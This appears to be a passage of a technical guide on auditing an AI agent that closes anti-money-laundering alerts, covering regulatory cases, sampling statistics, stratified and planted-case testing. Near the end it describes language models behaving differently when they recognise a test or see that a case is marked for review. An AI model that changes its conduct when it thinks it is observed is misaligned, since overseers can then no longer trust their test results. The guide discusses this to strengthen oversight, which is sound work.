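The reports themselves may contain errors or leave out important facts, particularly if an investigator copies an AI-written summary without checking it. People made such an omission at UBS Financial Services, the brokerage that FinCEN penalised in August 2026. In 2022 the firm filed two reports on a customer, covering 157 wires worth $20 million. According to FinCEN, neither mentioned a company that claimed to do marketing for a Mexican fruit and vegetable farm but actually received campaign money for a political party. The firm was right to escalate the customer,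 so a reviewer who checked only that decision would have missed the omission, which made the reports less useful to the police.

### What Community Federal closed

The OCC (2026) announced its order against Community Federal Savings Bank in May. The bank's payment processing business had grown quickly since 2020 and included many transfers involving foreign financial institutions. The OCC found that the bank had not adjusted its alerting system's criteria and thresholds to suit this growth. The bank's triage system was also faulty and closed alerts it should have escalated.

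The bank could therefore have missed suspicious payments at two stages. Some may never have triggered an alert because the thresholds were unsuitable, and others triggered one that the triage system closed. A check limited to alerts that reached an analyst would have covered neither group, whether or not the triage system used a language model.

Some secondhand accounts of the order claim more than the OCC found. The OCC found that the internal auditor had left high-risk areas, which the order does not name, out of the scope of its work. It did not find that nobody sampled the automatic closures, although Berkovic writes that this was the case. The order gives the closed alerts as a percentage of all the alerts the system received, but Banking Dive reported that the system had closed "a very high percentage" of the alerts that should have been escalated. The difference matters because a high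 closure rate across all alerts can be harmless. The invented bank's agent closes 86% of all alerts, and nearly all of those closures are correct.

An audit's scope, like a sampling frame, limits what its conclusions cover. If the auditor leaves out automatic closures, a clean result applies only to the rest of the programme. The audit report should therefore state how many decisions were out of scope and why, so that the board does not mistake a partial test for a complete one.

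### What UBS could not have sampled

At UBS, the problem arose before any alert was generated. Staff produced the Excel report on foreign currency wires in about a dozen steps, querying four systems and pasting the results together. According to FinCEN, the undercount came from code in the spreadsheet that picked out households with large monthly totals.

Comparing the number of alerts generated with the number closed would not have revealed this fault, because both counts left out the missing alerts. Someone had to go back to the original wires and calculate the household totals independently. In its review of Hong Kong banks, the HKMA similarly rebuilt the banks' monitoring scenarios from the written specifications, ran them and compared the resulting alerts with those from the live systems. Most of the live scenarios worked as intended.

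UBS replaced the report with an automated system in March 2021, but connected it to a partial data feed. When the firm examined one month of foreign currency wires in early 2022, it found that more than 5% had never reached the new system. Another 12% or so lacked some information about the other party. Some wires went missing because a payments team had changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD". The system had no queue for transactions it could not process, so nothing drew attention to them.

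UBS tested data quality before launch and produced monthly reports on the system's performance, which showed no problems. But no group was responsible for tracing the wire data back to its source. FinCEN found that the firm had failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign currency wires, worth over $10.5 billion, between 2019 and mid-2023. It imposed a penalty of $125 million, its largest against a brokerage under the Bank Secrecy Act.

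Reconciling the payment systems with the monitoring system every day might have exposed the partial feed within days. Most banks in the HKMA's review already reconciled their data regularly. But the comparison has to start from a complete record of payments, because two copies of the same partial feed would match.

The closed alerts at UBS did contain one clue, because the old report, meant for commodities accounts, sometimes picked up wires from other kinds of account. Staff closed those alerts as "generated in error" or "not in scope of the manual control", and nobody confirmed that another control was monitoring the wires. A reviewer who selected one of these closures and asked which control covered it could have uncovered a monitoring gap that extended well beyond that alert. The HKMA's *Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (2023) tells banks to be cautious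 about closing alerts with ready-made answers. Closures that share a stock reason belong in the sample, even if they look administrative.

### Testing activity that raised no alert

Even when all the data arrives, a monitoring rule needs a cutoff. Suppose the example bank's rule flags three cash deposits of $9,000 to $10,000 each in one week. The landscaping firm's deposits raise an alert, but three deposits of $8,800 do not.

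Below-threshold testing, which banks usually call below-the-line testing, is a way to check for cases that the rule narrowly misses. The team lowers the limit to $8,000 in a test copy of the monitoring system and runs the rule on last quarter's transactions. It removes the alerts that the live rule already raised, then investigates a random sample of the rest. If the lower limit adds 3,000 alerts and reviewers would escalate 6 out of a sample of 300, the bank has probably missed about 60 such cases, though the true number could be much higher or lower. The bank can then decide whether finding them justifies reviewing 3,000 more alerts a quarter.

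The CBUAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* includes this kind of threshold experiment as a way to adjust rules and reduce false alarms. Banks can also test higher thresholds. In an example from Abrigo's *Optimizing Your AML Program with Above the Line Below the Line Testing*, a bank that flags wires of $50,000 or more tries a limit of $100,000 and samples the resulting alerts to see whether they are useful. To learn what the higher limit would miss, the bank would also have to sample wires between the two amounts.

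A bank short of investigators has an obvious incentive to keep its thresholds high, but a staff shortage does not justify dismissing suspicious activity that reviewers find below them. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions that let available staff determine their test results.

This testing can find activity close to an existing rule, but not a method of laundering for which the bank has no rule. It also uses the same data as the live system. If a feed omits a wire, no threshold will catch it, and if a spreadsheet records a household's $400,000 of wires as $150,000, lowering the limit from $300,000 to $250,000 still won't flag them.

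The team can also read the transactions of a random sample of customers, including transactions that raised no alert, though most of this reading will turn up nothing. A more productive source may be the subpoenas that a bank receives for customers' records, which the FFIEC includes among the material for examiners to review. Suppose the bank received subpoenas about 40 customers in a year and had already raised alerts on only 15 of them. The team could examine the other 25 to see whether their transactions were suspicious and, if so, which rule should have caught them. The 15 out of 40 would not be a detection rate for the whole bank, because it leaves out every launderer the authorities have not noticed.

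## How many decisions to check

Once the invented bank has a complete list of its agent's 200,000 closures, the number it needs to read depends mainly on how low an error rate it wants to show, and hardly at all on the length of the list. Reading 59 files can be enough to show that fewer than 5% of the closures are wrong, but showing that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes about 3,000.

These figures come from attribute sampling, in which a reviewer marks each file as right or wrong. They apply to a simple random sample, where every closure is equally likely to be chosen. They also assume the reviewer marks every file correctly, but real reviewers make mistakes.

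### A sample with no errors

If a share p of the closures is wrong, a file picked at random is correct with probability 1 − p, and n such files are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When 5% of closures are wrong, a sample of 10 files contains no errors 60% of the time, so a clean result means very little. A sample of 59 contains no errors slightly less than 5% of the time, so a clean result is fairly strong evidence that the agent's error rate is below 5%.

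To plan a sample, the team first chooses a tolerable error rate, p, which is the highest rate at which the bank would still rely on the process. It then solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the sample size, n, and rounds up.

| Tolerable error rate | Files to read, with no errors found | Reading time at 20 minutes a file | Wrong closures in 200,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours | 10,000 |
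| 1% | 299 | 100 hours | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 hours | 200 |

If a sample contains no errors, the team can solve the equation for p to find the highest error rate that remains reasonably possible. For small rates, this upper bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. By this rule, a surgeon with 300 operations and no injuries can claim with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 1%.

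The 95% describes how the method performs over many samples. If an agent's true error rate is 1%, about one in twenty random samples of 299 files will contain no errors, and the bank will wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%. Auditors sometimes accept more risk than this. A footnote in the PCAOB sampling standard gives 5% to 10% as a possible range for this risk when testing a company's controls. At 10% risk, the sample for a tolerable error rate of 5% drops from 59 files to 45.

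An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound as a cautious estimate may lead to errors in later calculations. If a bank reads 300 random closures a week for 13 weeks and finds no errors, each week's bound is about 1%, which adds up to as many as 2,000 wrong closures over the quarter. But the combined sample of 3,900 clean files gives a bound of about 0.08%, or roughly 150 wrong closures.

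The paper's alternative is to combine the sample with what people already know. Suppose a bank treats its earlier reviews as equivalent to finding two errors in 1,000 files. After finding no errors in a new sample of 300, its estimate becomes two in 1,300, or 0.15%, which is more believable than zero or 1%. But the earlier reviews may concern an older version of the agent, in which case the estimate would combine evidence about two different systems.

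### Borrowing the auditors' 5%

The table's first row is close to an example in the PCAOB standard. In that example, an auditor can tolerate a 5% rate of deviations (cases where staff did not apply a control as prescribed). Finding none in 60 items may be good enough, but finding two or more may not be. The standard doesn't cover exactly one deviation. By the same arithmetic as before, the true rate could then be as high as 7.7%, so one deviation wouldn't support a 5% rate either.

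A compliance department that copies this sample size also copies the 5% tolerable rate, which suits auditors for reasons that do not apply to closed alerts. The PCAOB points out that a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, so there are usually fewer errors in the accounts than deviations. It suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less where the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more where other tests support the same conclusion. A wrongly closed alert is already the error the bank is trying to prevent, and there may be no later test to catch it, so few banks would knowingly accept 10,000 of them a quarter.

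### The percentage fallacy

Many teams review a fixed percentage of their files. The UK guidance for police disclosure units, for example, recommends at least 5% of closed cases. But the strength of the evidence depends on the number of files read, so small operations that use a fixed percentage read far too few.

With a 5% sample, a trade finance desk that closes 200 alerts a quarter would review 10 of them. Even if all 10 were closed correctly, the desk's true error rate could still be near 26%, or about 50 wrong closures. A bank with 500,000 closures would review 25,000, which would keep about 17 people busy for the whole quarter. Finding no errors in that sample would put the bank's error rate below about 0.012%.

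Berkovic calls the larger sample wasteful. That is fair if the bank only wants to show that its error rate is below 1%, which takes 299 files. The criticism is weaker if the bank needs to demonstrate a rate of one in several thousand, or wants to find and correct individual mistakes. Berkovic also writes that no US regulator publishes a minimum sample size or benchmark error rate for this work, so a bank that uses 5% is following a convention and has to justify it.

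It may seem odd that the size of the list makes so little difference. A cook tasting soup has a similar experience, because one spoonful is as informative about a large pot as a small one, provided someone has stirred it. For tests of account balances, the PCAOB likewise says that the number of items has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small. The exact calculation for a finite list shows where "very small" begins:

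| Closures on the list | Clean files needed to show that fewer than 1% are wrong | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 155 | 78% |
| 2,000 | 277 | 14% |
| 20,000 | 296 | 1.5% |
| 200,000 | 298 | 0.15% |

The trade finance desk has to read most of its 200 files because 1% of them is only two closures, and the team could easily miss both in a smaller sample. It might be reasonable to read all 200, which would take about 67 hours.

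### Plans that allow some errors

A good agent can often fail a check that requires a perfect sample. If the bank tolerates a 5% error rate and the agent's true rate is 1%, a random sample of 59 decisions has a 45% chance of containing at least one error, so the agent will fail nearly half its checks.

Manufacturers dealt with this problem long ago by taking a larger sample and allowing a few defects. Their acceptance plans set the sample size and the most errors a passing sample may contain. If the sample is 93 files and one error is allowed, an agent with a 5% error rate passes about 5% of the time, the same as with 59 files and no errors allowed. But an agent with a 1% error rate fails about 24% of the time instead of 45%.

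The chance of passing at each possible error rate is a plan's operating characteristic, usually drawn as a curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute's engineering handbook, calculates it by adding the binomial probabilities of finding no errors, one error and so on up to the number allowed. For 93 files and one error, the sum is (1 − p)⁹³ + 93p(1 − p)⁹². The same method gives these chances of passing:

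| True error rate | 59 files, no errors allowed | 93 files, one allowed | 181 files, four allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 70% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three plans protect the bank equally well against a 5% error rate. The larger ones take longer to review but fail fewer good agents. They also pass more agents with a 2% error rate, which is acceptable only if the bank can tolerate any error rate below 5%.

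To design a plan, NIST starts with two points on the curve, an acceptable error rate at which batches should nearly always pass and an unacceptable one at which they should nearly always fail. A computer then searches for the sample size and error allowance that come closest to both. Choosing these numbers by intuition is risky because a plan can be more lenient than it sounds. NIST's example allows three errors in 52 items, and it passes a batch with 5% defects 74% of the time and one with 10% defects 22% of the time.

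Failing a good batch can create a lot of work. In some factories, inspectors examine every item in a batch that fails. In NIST's example, with batches of 10,000 and 3% defects, they examine an average of 753 items per batch, though the sample is only 52. If the invented bank did this with its weekly batches of about 15,400 closures, sampling 93 files and allowing one error, an agent with a 1% error rate would leave it with an average of about 3,700 files to read a week, which would take more than 30 people.

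### The inspection standard

The main international standard for acceptance plans is *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The January 2026 edition is the first new one since 1999. ISO says the standard can also apply to records and administrative procedures, so using it for closed alerts seems reasonable.

The standard is organised around the acceptance quality limit, the highest average percentage of defects that the buyer considers acceptable. A plan labelled "1%" is therefore meant to pass most batches with 1% defects. If an assurance team takes the label to guarantee that at most 1% of closures are wrong, it will have much weaker evidence than it thinks. The previous edition advised people with an isolated batch to consult the operating characteristic curves before choosing a plan, which is still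 sensible for a one-off review of an AI agent.

The standard also has switching rules for a continuing series of batches. Inspection becomes stricter when quality falls, and it can become lighter, or inspectors can skip some batches, when quality has been consistently good. ISO says the prospect of rejected batches puts economic and psychological pressure on the producer to keep quality up. When an AI agent makes the decisions, that pressure has to fall on the vendor or the manager who owns the system.

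ISO designed these rules for batches from one production process, and users have to apply them separately to each process. A new model or an edited prompt may count as a new process, so a bank that has qualified for lighter checks should return to normal checks after such a change, without waiting for a batch to fail.

### What 300 files tell the invented bank

At the invented bank's error rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 wrong closures on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. The team would therefore be more likely than not to spend 100 hours reading and find no errors.

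The team could still truthfully report 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. But 1% of the closures is 2,000, five times the number that were actually wrong. If the team reports only that reviewers found no errors in 300 files, the board may well conclude that none of the closures were wrong.

Finding one wrong closure would lead to an overestimate, because one in 300 corresponds to 667 in the whole quarter. A sample of 300 can produce an estimate of zero or 667, but nothing near 400. If the team instead read 3,000 files and found the expected six wrong closures, the 95% range for the quarter would be about 150 to 870. That range is still wide, but it rules out both a perfect agent and one that made 2,000 wrong closures.

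With an acceptance plan borrowed from elsewhere, this bank would probably miss a fivefold rise in its agent's error rate. If the bank checked 93 files and allowed one error, the agent would pass 98% of the time at its current error rate of 0.2%. If that rate rose to 1%, the agent would still pass 76% of the time.

A tolerable rate of 0.5%, or 1,000 wrong closures a quarter, is closer to what the bank might choose. Reading 598 files and allowing no errors would meet that standard, but the agent would fail 70% of the time even though its error rate is well within the limit. Reading about 2,630 files and allowing seven errors would let it pass about 84% of the time, while an agent with a 0.5% error rate would pass only about 5% of the time. The larger sample needs nearly two full-time reviewers. Simple random sampling takes a lot of reviewer time when errors are this rare, which is the main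 reason to sample some groups of alerts more heavily than others.

### The test of one

Financial auditors often use a sample of one for controls that software carries out. If a payment system is supposed to block any invoice without a matching order, an auditor may submit one such invoice, check that the system blocks it, and then test one case of each other type. Testing 60 invoices of the same type would add little, because the program handles them all the same way.

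The auditing standards support this reasoning. Under AUASB's *ASA 330*, the Australian version of an international standard, auditors can expect an automated control to keep working consistently, given "the inherent consistency of IT processing", unless someone changes the application, including its tables and permanent data. In the US, PCAOB's *AS 2201* allows auditors to carry a test forward from an earlier year, which it calls benchmarking, if they verify that the control has not changed and if the company's general controls over program changes and access are effective.

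A language model that closes alerts can give different answers on the same alert from run to run, so it breaks the assumption of consistency even if nobody changes it. If the agent would escalate the landscaping firm's alert in three runs out of ten, a single run has a 70% chance of showing no escalation. A reviewer needs nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one.

Some systems can reduce this variation, such as by always choosing the model's most likely next word. Repeating the same alert may then give the same answer every time, but the tester still learns little about how the system will handle the next alert. A fixed rule for cash deposits treats a landscaper and a roofer alike unless someone wrote an exception, but a language model might close one's alert and escalate the other's because of how somebody worded the customer file. The tester cannot list the types of case in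 advance and try one of each, because nobody knows which details will affect the model's decision.

Benchmarking also depends on the system staying the same. AS 2201 describes it as especially effective for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let the customer modify the code. A customer may be unable to change a language model that runs on the vendor's servers, but the vendor may still update it every month. Even an unchanged program can fail when its inputs change. In the standard's example, a control designed for positive amounts stops working once negative amounts appear in the file. An agent tested on domestic cash businesses could similarly fail when the bank starts serving payment companies abroad.

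A test of one is still useful for the ordinary software around the agent, but testers need a sample of decisions to check the agent's own judgement. If a fixed gate in that software is supposed to stop the agent from closing any alert with a sanctions match, a tester can try one match of each relevant kind and check that nobody has changed the gate.

The auditing standards may soon change. In late 2025, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standard behind the Australian one, held eight roundtables with more than 240 participants on the opportunities and challenges of using AI in audits and other assurance work (IAASB, *Technology Quality Management Roundtables*, 2026). In August, IAASB (2026) proposed revising its standards on audit evidence and on how auditors respond to risk. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit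 Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the changes include clarifying that auditors may sometimes use evidence from a previous period. For an AI agent, that evidence would be of little use without proof that the agent, its instructions and its cases had all stayed much the same.

### Errors that cluster

AI errors often come in groups. If the agent's search for earlier alerts fails for two days and returns an empty list, the agent may wrongly close hundreds of alerts because the customers appear to have clean histories. The rule of three doesn't hold for these errors because they share a cause, and O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* says the rule requires independent events with a constant probability.

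Whether errors are clustered or spread out doesn't affect the chance that a sample misses them, provided the quarter is over and the team draws at random from the whole list. By then the wrong closures have already happened, and only the selection is random. If 400 closures, or 0.2% of the list, were wrong, each draw has a 0.2% chance of picking one, whether all 400 happened on two days or were spread over the quarter. A sample of 300 misses them all about 55% of the time.

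Clustering causes trouble when the team selects days instead of closures. Reviewers may find it convenient to pick five of the quarter's 63 working days and read 60 files from each. If the fault was confined to two of the 63 days, the chance of missing both is (58 × 57) ÷ (63 × 62), or about 85%. Reading every closure from the same five days wouldn't lower that chance. To get it down to 5%, the team would have to include 49 days.

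Less extreme clustering also weakens a sample taken from a few days. Survey statisticians adjust for it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of files sampled per day and ρ measures how similar results are within a day, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With 60 files a day and a ρ of only 0.05, the divisor is 3.95. The 300 files carry about as much information as 76 chosen at random from the quarter, so the team should not report them as a random sample of 300.

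The PCAOB says that auditors should ideally use a method that can select items from the entire period. A bank with a database of closures can do this easily. It can number all 200,000 and have a computer draw 300 at random, or pick a random starting point and take every 667th closure in chronological order. If the team saves the list and the random seed (the number that starts the computer's selection), someone else can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody replaced an awkward file.

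### Last quarter and the next one

A random sample supports a conclusion about the closures on the list, but no sample size can guarantee anything about closures the agent has yet to make. Even if the bank read all 200,000 files and knew the quarter's error rate exactly, the vendor could update the model the next day, which could change the error rate.

If the bank uses last quarter's result as a forecast, it assumes that the chance of error will stay the same, and it needs separate evidence for that. It can check whether the agent or its mix of alerts has changed, but it cannot easily tell whether launderers have changed their methods. If launderers learn that seasonal businesses attract few questions, more of them will set up landscaping firms, and the agent will make more mistakes even though it has not changed.

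If the team samples regularly, the bank spends less time relying on an old result. If the error rate jumps to 2% one week, the team needs to read 149 random closures from that week to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Over 13 weeks that comes to 1,937 files, or about 650 hours. But at the usual rate of 0.2%, about a quarter of the weekly samples would also contain at least one error, so the team could not tell from a single error whether the agent had got worse.

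## Finding rare and serious errors

A bank usually has some idea where wrong closures are likely, but a simple random sample doesn't use that knowledge. Suppose the invented bank classes 10,000 of its agent's 200,000 closures as high risk because of the customer's rating, the countries involved or the amount of cash. Of these, 300 (3%) are wrong. Of the other 190,000, only 100 (about 0.05%) are wrong. The bank knows the size of each group but not the number of errors in it.

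The assurance team has time to read 300 files. A simple random sample would include about 15 high-risk closures and have only a 36% chance of finding a wrong one. If the team instead draws 200 files at random from the high-risk group and 100 from the rest, the chance of finding at least one high-risk error rises to 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or 99.8%. On average, it would find six such errors.

This design is called stratified random sampling. The team divides the 200,000 closures into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It has to assign every closure to one stratum before anyone reads the files, using facts that the bank holds for all of them.

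### Weighting the results

Six errors in 300 files is a rate of 2%, ten times the true rate of 0.2%. The raw figure is too high because two-thirds of the sample is high risk, compared with 5% of all closures. To correct it, the team counts each high-risk file as 50 closures (10,000 ÷ 200) and each of the others as 1,900 (190,000 ÷ 100). In general:

estimated wrong closures = Σ Nₕ × eₕ ÷ nₕ

Here Nₕ is the number of closures in stratum h, nₕ is the number of files the team read from that stratum, and eₕ is the number of errors the team found. The Σ means adding up the results for all strata.

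Over many samples, this estimate averages exactly 400, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. About 95% of the time, the 100 files from the large stratum contain no errors, and the estimate is around 300. In most of the remaining cases, they contain one error, which adds 1,900 and raises the estimate to about 2,200, or 1.1% of closures.

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. For a stratified sample it is the square root of:

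Σ Nₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × pₕ(1 − pₕ) ÷ nₕ

where pₕ is the stratum's error rate. For this design it comes to about 450, which is larger than the 400 errors the team is trying to count. A simple random sample of 300 does slightly worse, at about 515. The stratified sample is therefore far better at finding a high-risk error but only a little better at estimating the total.

The formula can also mislead a team that uses the error rates from its own sample. If the 100 files from the large stratum are all correct, the formula gives that stratum zero errors and zero uncertainty. With six high-risk errors, the team would report a 95% range of about 65 to 535 wrong closures. But by the zero-error calculation, 100 correct files could come from a stratum with as many as 5,600 wrong closures. The report to the board needs to include that figure too.

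### Dividing the files between strata

The team could divide its 300 files in other ways:

| High-risk files | Other files | Chance of finding a high-risk error | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (proportional) | 285 | 37% | 510 |
| 84 (Neyman) | 216 | 92% | 350 |
| 150 (equal) | 150 | 99% | 380 |
| 200 | 100 | 99.8% | 450 |

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the population. The OCC tells examiners to use it when the size of each segment matters. In its example, examiners need 29 loans from three sales channels with 12,000, 5,000 and 3,000 loans, and after rounding up they take 18, 8 and 5. Their conclusion covers all 20,000 loans together, and to draw one about each channel they would have to treat each as a separate population.

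Neyman allocation, which dates from a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of files:

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ ÷ Σ NₕSₕ

Here n is the total number of files, and Sₕ is the standard deviation within the stratum, √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). NₕSₕ is about 1,706 for the high-risk stratum and 4,358 for the other, so the high-risk stratum gets 28% of the files. The safer closures get the rest because there are so many of them that a small uncertainty about their error rate amounts to a large number of alerts.

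The formula can also account for reading time and harm. If high-risk files take four times as long to read, the team divides each stratum's NₕSₕ by the square root of its reading time, which halves the high-risk figure relative to the other. If errors in one stratum do more harm, the team multiplies that stratum's figure by the relative harm. Suppose the bank considers a wrong high-risk closure five times as serious as any other. The figures become 8,530 for the high-risk stratum and 4,358 for the other, and the best division for estimating total harm is 199 high-risk files and 101 others. The 200/100 design is therefore sensible for a bank with those priorities, though someone senior should decide on the factor of five.

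None of these divisions gives a precise count from 300 files. To reduce the standard error to 100, the bank would need about 7,700 files in a simple random sample or 3,500 with Neyman allocation, which would save nearly 1,400 hours. It could also read all 10,000 high-risk closures, which would take about seven people the whole quarter. If they made no mistakes, they would find three-quarters of the agent's wrong closures, which the bank could then correct.

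Savings this large depend on how well the strata separate good decisions from bad ones. If the bank's risk classes were useless and both strata had an error rate of 0.2%, the weighted estimate would still be right on average, but the 200/100 design would have a standard error of about 850, much worse than a simple random sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which combines human reviews with AI grades, found a smaller saving. Sampling two strata at different rates cut the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%.

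The bank also doesn't know the error rates in advance. *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out that in practice people have to learn the spread within each stratum from the samples. The team can start with last quarter's results, but if a stratum's sample contained no errors, the formula gives that stratum no files, so the team needs to set a minimum number of files per stratum.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested several ways of using automatic scores to choose which AI answers people should grade. Unequal allocation helped in some data sets but made results worse in others, where human grades varied a lot even when the automatic scores were confident. Moderate adjustments based on early grades reduced errors for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but the usual 95% ranges then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting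 with proportional allocation. That is too cautious for the invented bank, where it would mean reading only 15 high-risk files, but it is a good reason to change the allocation gradually.

### Giving each closure its own chance

A team can also give every closure a different chance of selection. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952, corrects for this:

estimated wrong closures = Σ yᵢ ÷ πᵢ

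The sum covers the files in the sample. For each file i, yᵢ is 1 if the closure was wrong and 0 if it was right, and πᵢ is the chance that the team would select it. A wrong closure with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 when it is in the sample, so on average it adds one to the total. The weights of 50 and 1,900 are a simple case of this method. The method works only if every closure has some chance of selection and the team knows that chance.

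Suppose the bank selects closures in proportion to the money involved. If the 200,000 alerts cover $4 billion, a $400,000 alert has a 3% chance of being among the 300 files, and a weight of 33. An $800 alert has a chance of about 1 in 16,700, so if it is selected and was wrongly closed, it adds about 16,700 to the estimated number of wrong closures. The bank can keep every weight to 1,000 or less by selecting 200 of the files with an equal chance for each alert and the other 100 by value. Value is also a poor guide to some serious crimes, since terrorists often need very little money.

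Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with large weights in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They used a smaller model's uncertainty to decide which of a larger model's answers to check. When each answer had its own weight, the method did no better than simple random sampling, because a few errors where the smaller model's uncertainty was low could dominate the estimate. Grouping the answers into five strata worked better, reducing the squared error by up to 28%. A few strata will also be easier for most banks to explain to an examiner.

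### Estimating, searching and testing a suspicion

A team that wants to find as many bad closures as possible should pick the files it suspects are wrong rather than a random sample. It might sort the list by amount, look for closures with identical wording, or follow up a tip from an investigator. If it reads 150 files this way and finds 12 wrong closures, the bank should reopen all 12 alerts. But the team cannot use 12 out of 150 to estimate the error rate for all closures, even with weights, because nobody knows how likely each file was to be selected.

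Checking more of the riskiest cases can greatly inflate the error rate, as an example in the OCC handbook shows. Examiners check whether a bank should have stopped counting the interest on 100 troubled loans as income. They read all four loans in the two riskiest categories and ten from each of the other two. They find errors in five of the 24 loans, or 21%, and four of the five are in the riskiest categories. If the examiners had drawn each group of ten at random, weighting the results by category size would have given an estimate of 9% for all 100 loans. Because they chose the loans by judgement, the OCC allows them to report only that they sampled 24 loans and found five errors.

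To test a suspected weakness, the team needs a narrower question and a random sample. If it thinks the agent accepts seasonal income too readily, it can list every closure whose rationale mentions seasonal income. Suppose there are 1,200, and a random sample of 150 contains 9 wrong closures. The team can report an error rate of about 6% for this group, with a range of roughly 30 to 130 wrong closures, but it cannot apply that rate to the other 198,800 closures.

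Berkovic recommends risk-weighted, random and targeted samples of closed alerts, and calls a single error rate across all three "statistically meaningless". That is right for the targeted sample, but the random and risk-weighted samples can support a joint estimate if the team knows each closed alert's overall chance of selection. The team should still report that estimate, the mistakes it found by searching and the results of any targeted test separately. If a board sees them combined in one percentage, it can't tell whether the agent got worse or the reviewers got better at finding errors.

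Hard cases are also unreliable for predicting whether a new version will do better or worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary past conversations through new models to forecast how often each would misbehave once released. They compared these forecasts with results from difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

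A bank could do something similar by running a random sample of last quarter's alerts through a new version of its agent, but the test copy has to match the live system closely. One kind of misbehaviour in the OpenAI study was 21 times as common as forecast, apparently because the test setup differed from the real one.

Nobody outside the assurance team should know in advance which closures it will read, whatever the sample is for. If the operating team learns that reviews always cover the first week of the month, it may give that week's alerts extra attention, and the sample will make the rest of the month look better than it was. The same problem can arise if the software marks alerts for review before the agent decides them and the agent can read the mark. It is safer to draw the sample after the decisions are final, on dates that vary. A few random picks from every stratum can also reveal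 kinds of error that a targeted search would miss because nobody thought to look for them.

### Planted cases

Because wrong closures are so rare, a random sample reveals very little about how the agent handles alerts it should escalate. The team can get more evidence by writing such alerts itself and running them through the test copy of the agent alongside ordinary alerts. These invented alerts, called planted cases, each have a known right answer.

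A team can build a planted case from a real alert that the agent closed correctly. It disguises the customer and changes a few facts so that closing the alert would be wrong. In the landscaping firm's case, the customer file could list the business as closed from December to February, while the cash deposits arrive in January. The garden machinery supplier could be a month-old company registered at the landscaper's address. The rest of the evidence has to fit these changes, including the account history and whatever the agent finds when it looks up the supplier. Two investigators then decide the case independently, without knowing the intended answer, and the team discards it if either would close the alert.

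The team also needs harmless cases that look similar, because otherwise an agent that escalates everything would get a perfect score. The cases should vary in difficulty too. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and its partners did this on a larger scale. They took anonymised bank data, added expert-defined laundering patterns, varied the patterns, and generated an artificial data set from the result. They then used standard industry methods to check that the patterns were neither too easy nor too hard to find.

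Suppose the invented bank plants 200 cases that deserve escalation, and the agent escalates 170. Its detection rate is 85%, with a 95% range of about 79% to 90%. The breakdown by type may be more useful than the total. If the agent caught 48 of 50 structuring cases but only 30 of 50 that disguised payments as trade, the team knows to look next at the real trade-related cases the agent closed.

The 85% detection rate applies to the cases the team wrote. Of the 4,000 real alerts that deserve escalation, the agent misses 400, or 10%. A team that applied the 15% miss rate from the planted cases would expect 600, possibly because the planted cases were harder. The planted cases also cover only known laundering methods, and Gosland and colleagues warn that firms may tune their systems to the planted patterns without getting better at detecting anything else. The team should therefore replace the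 cases regularly and keep them hidden from the people who maintain the agent.

The FCA also tests sanctions screening with made-up data. According to UK Finance, a trade association, firms load this data into their own systems. In the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 90% of test alerts identified the right sanctioned party. The figure was 75% when the test used slightly different forms of names, such as minor misspellings. These are percentages of alerts, so they seem to leave out test names that raised no alert, which a detection rate would have to include.

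The regulator also found faults that a random sample of alerts would have missed. Some systems ignored one-word names or names containing digits. In others, a title such as "Dr" could lower the match score enough to prevent an alert, or a name that exceeded the character limit failed without triggering an alert.

Planted cases have to resemble ordinary work because a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave better because it is under observation, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, often made the tests recognisable.

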